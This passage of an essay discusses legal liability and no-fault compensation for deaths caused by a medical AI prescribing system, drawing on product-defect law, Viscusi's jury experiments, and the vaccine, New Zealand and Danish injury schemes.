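| The system with extra questions, and a test only for people with symptoms | 36 |

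Requiring tests for everyone would save the five, but the delays would kill 12 others, so leaving out that requirement isn't a defect. The extra questions would save four of the five with little downside. If the developer could have added them, it should be liable for the man's death, even though its product saved 20 lives overall. The product should be compared with the best design that was reasonably available, not with ordinary care.

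Courts don't treat a useful drug as defective just because it kills a few patients, and the developer might argue that the same should apply to its AI system. That comparison is fair only for deaths that no feasible change to the system would prevent. Programmers can often make a system safer by adding a question for it to ask, whereas removing a drug's side effect often means losing its benefit.

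European courts would ask what level of safety people are entitled to expect. A lower death rate would help the developer's defence, but it might not be enough. A court could reasonably decide that anyone renewing a lisinopril prescription is entitled to be asked about their kidneys.

A developer may also fear what a jury will think of its calculations. In experiments by the economist Kip Viscusi, published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies that had weighed the cost of safety against lives. If real jurors react the same way, developers have a reason not to write down what their systems maximise, which would make the systems harder to check. Courts should penalise a developer only for choosing a bad trade-off or hiding it, so that developers can safely put their trade-offs in writing.

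### Compensation without fault

If no better design was available, the man's family would probably lose in court. That seems unfair, because the other patients benefit from the system that harmed him. A no-fault scheme could pay his family without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective.

Vaccines are the closest precedent. A vaccine can save many lives and seriously injure a few people while working as intended. Since the 1980s the United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries from a fund. A tax on vaccines finances the fund, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. For the blood pressure system, paying $1 million for each of the five deaths would cost $50 per patient per year.

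New Zealand and Denmark have broader schemes. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment, whether or not anyone was at fault, but they generally can't sue for damages as well. Denmark pays if an experienced specialist would have avoided the injury. It can also pay for an unavoidable injury that was rarer and more serious than a patient should reasonably have to endure, which could cover the man's death.

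No-fault schemes can help many people who would never sue. Localio and colleagues (1991) estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York hospitals filed a malpractice claim. But administrators still have to decide whether treatment caused the injury, which is difficult when a patient was already ill. A scheme may also exclude injuries caused by the kinds of decisions that optimisers make. New Zealand's scheme doesn't cover injuries caused solely by decisions about allocating resources, so it probably wouldn't compensate for the death of someone whose liver transplant was allocated by formula to another patient.

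The main objection is that developers may take less care if a fund pays for their mistakes. A scheme could reduce this problem by charging each developer according to its product's injury record and recovering the full cost when a safer design was available. It should also investigate each serious injury and publish the cause. The man's family would then get money without a long lawsuit, and the developer would still have a reason to add the questions about kidneys.
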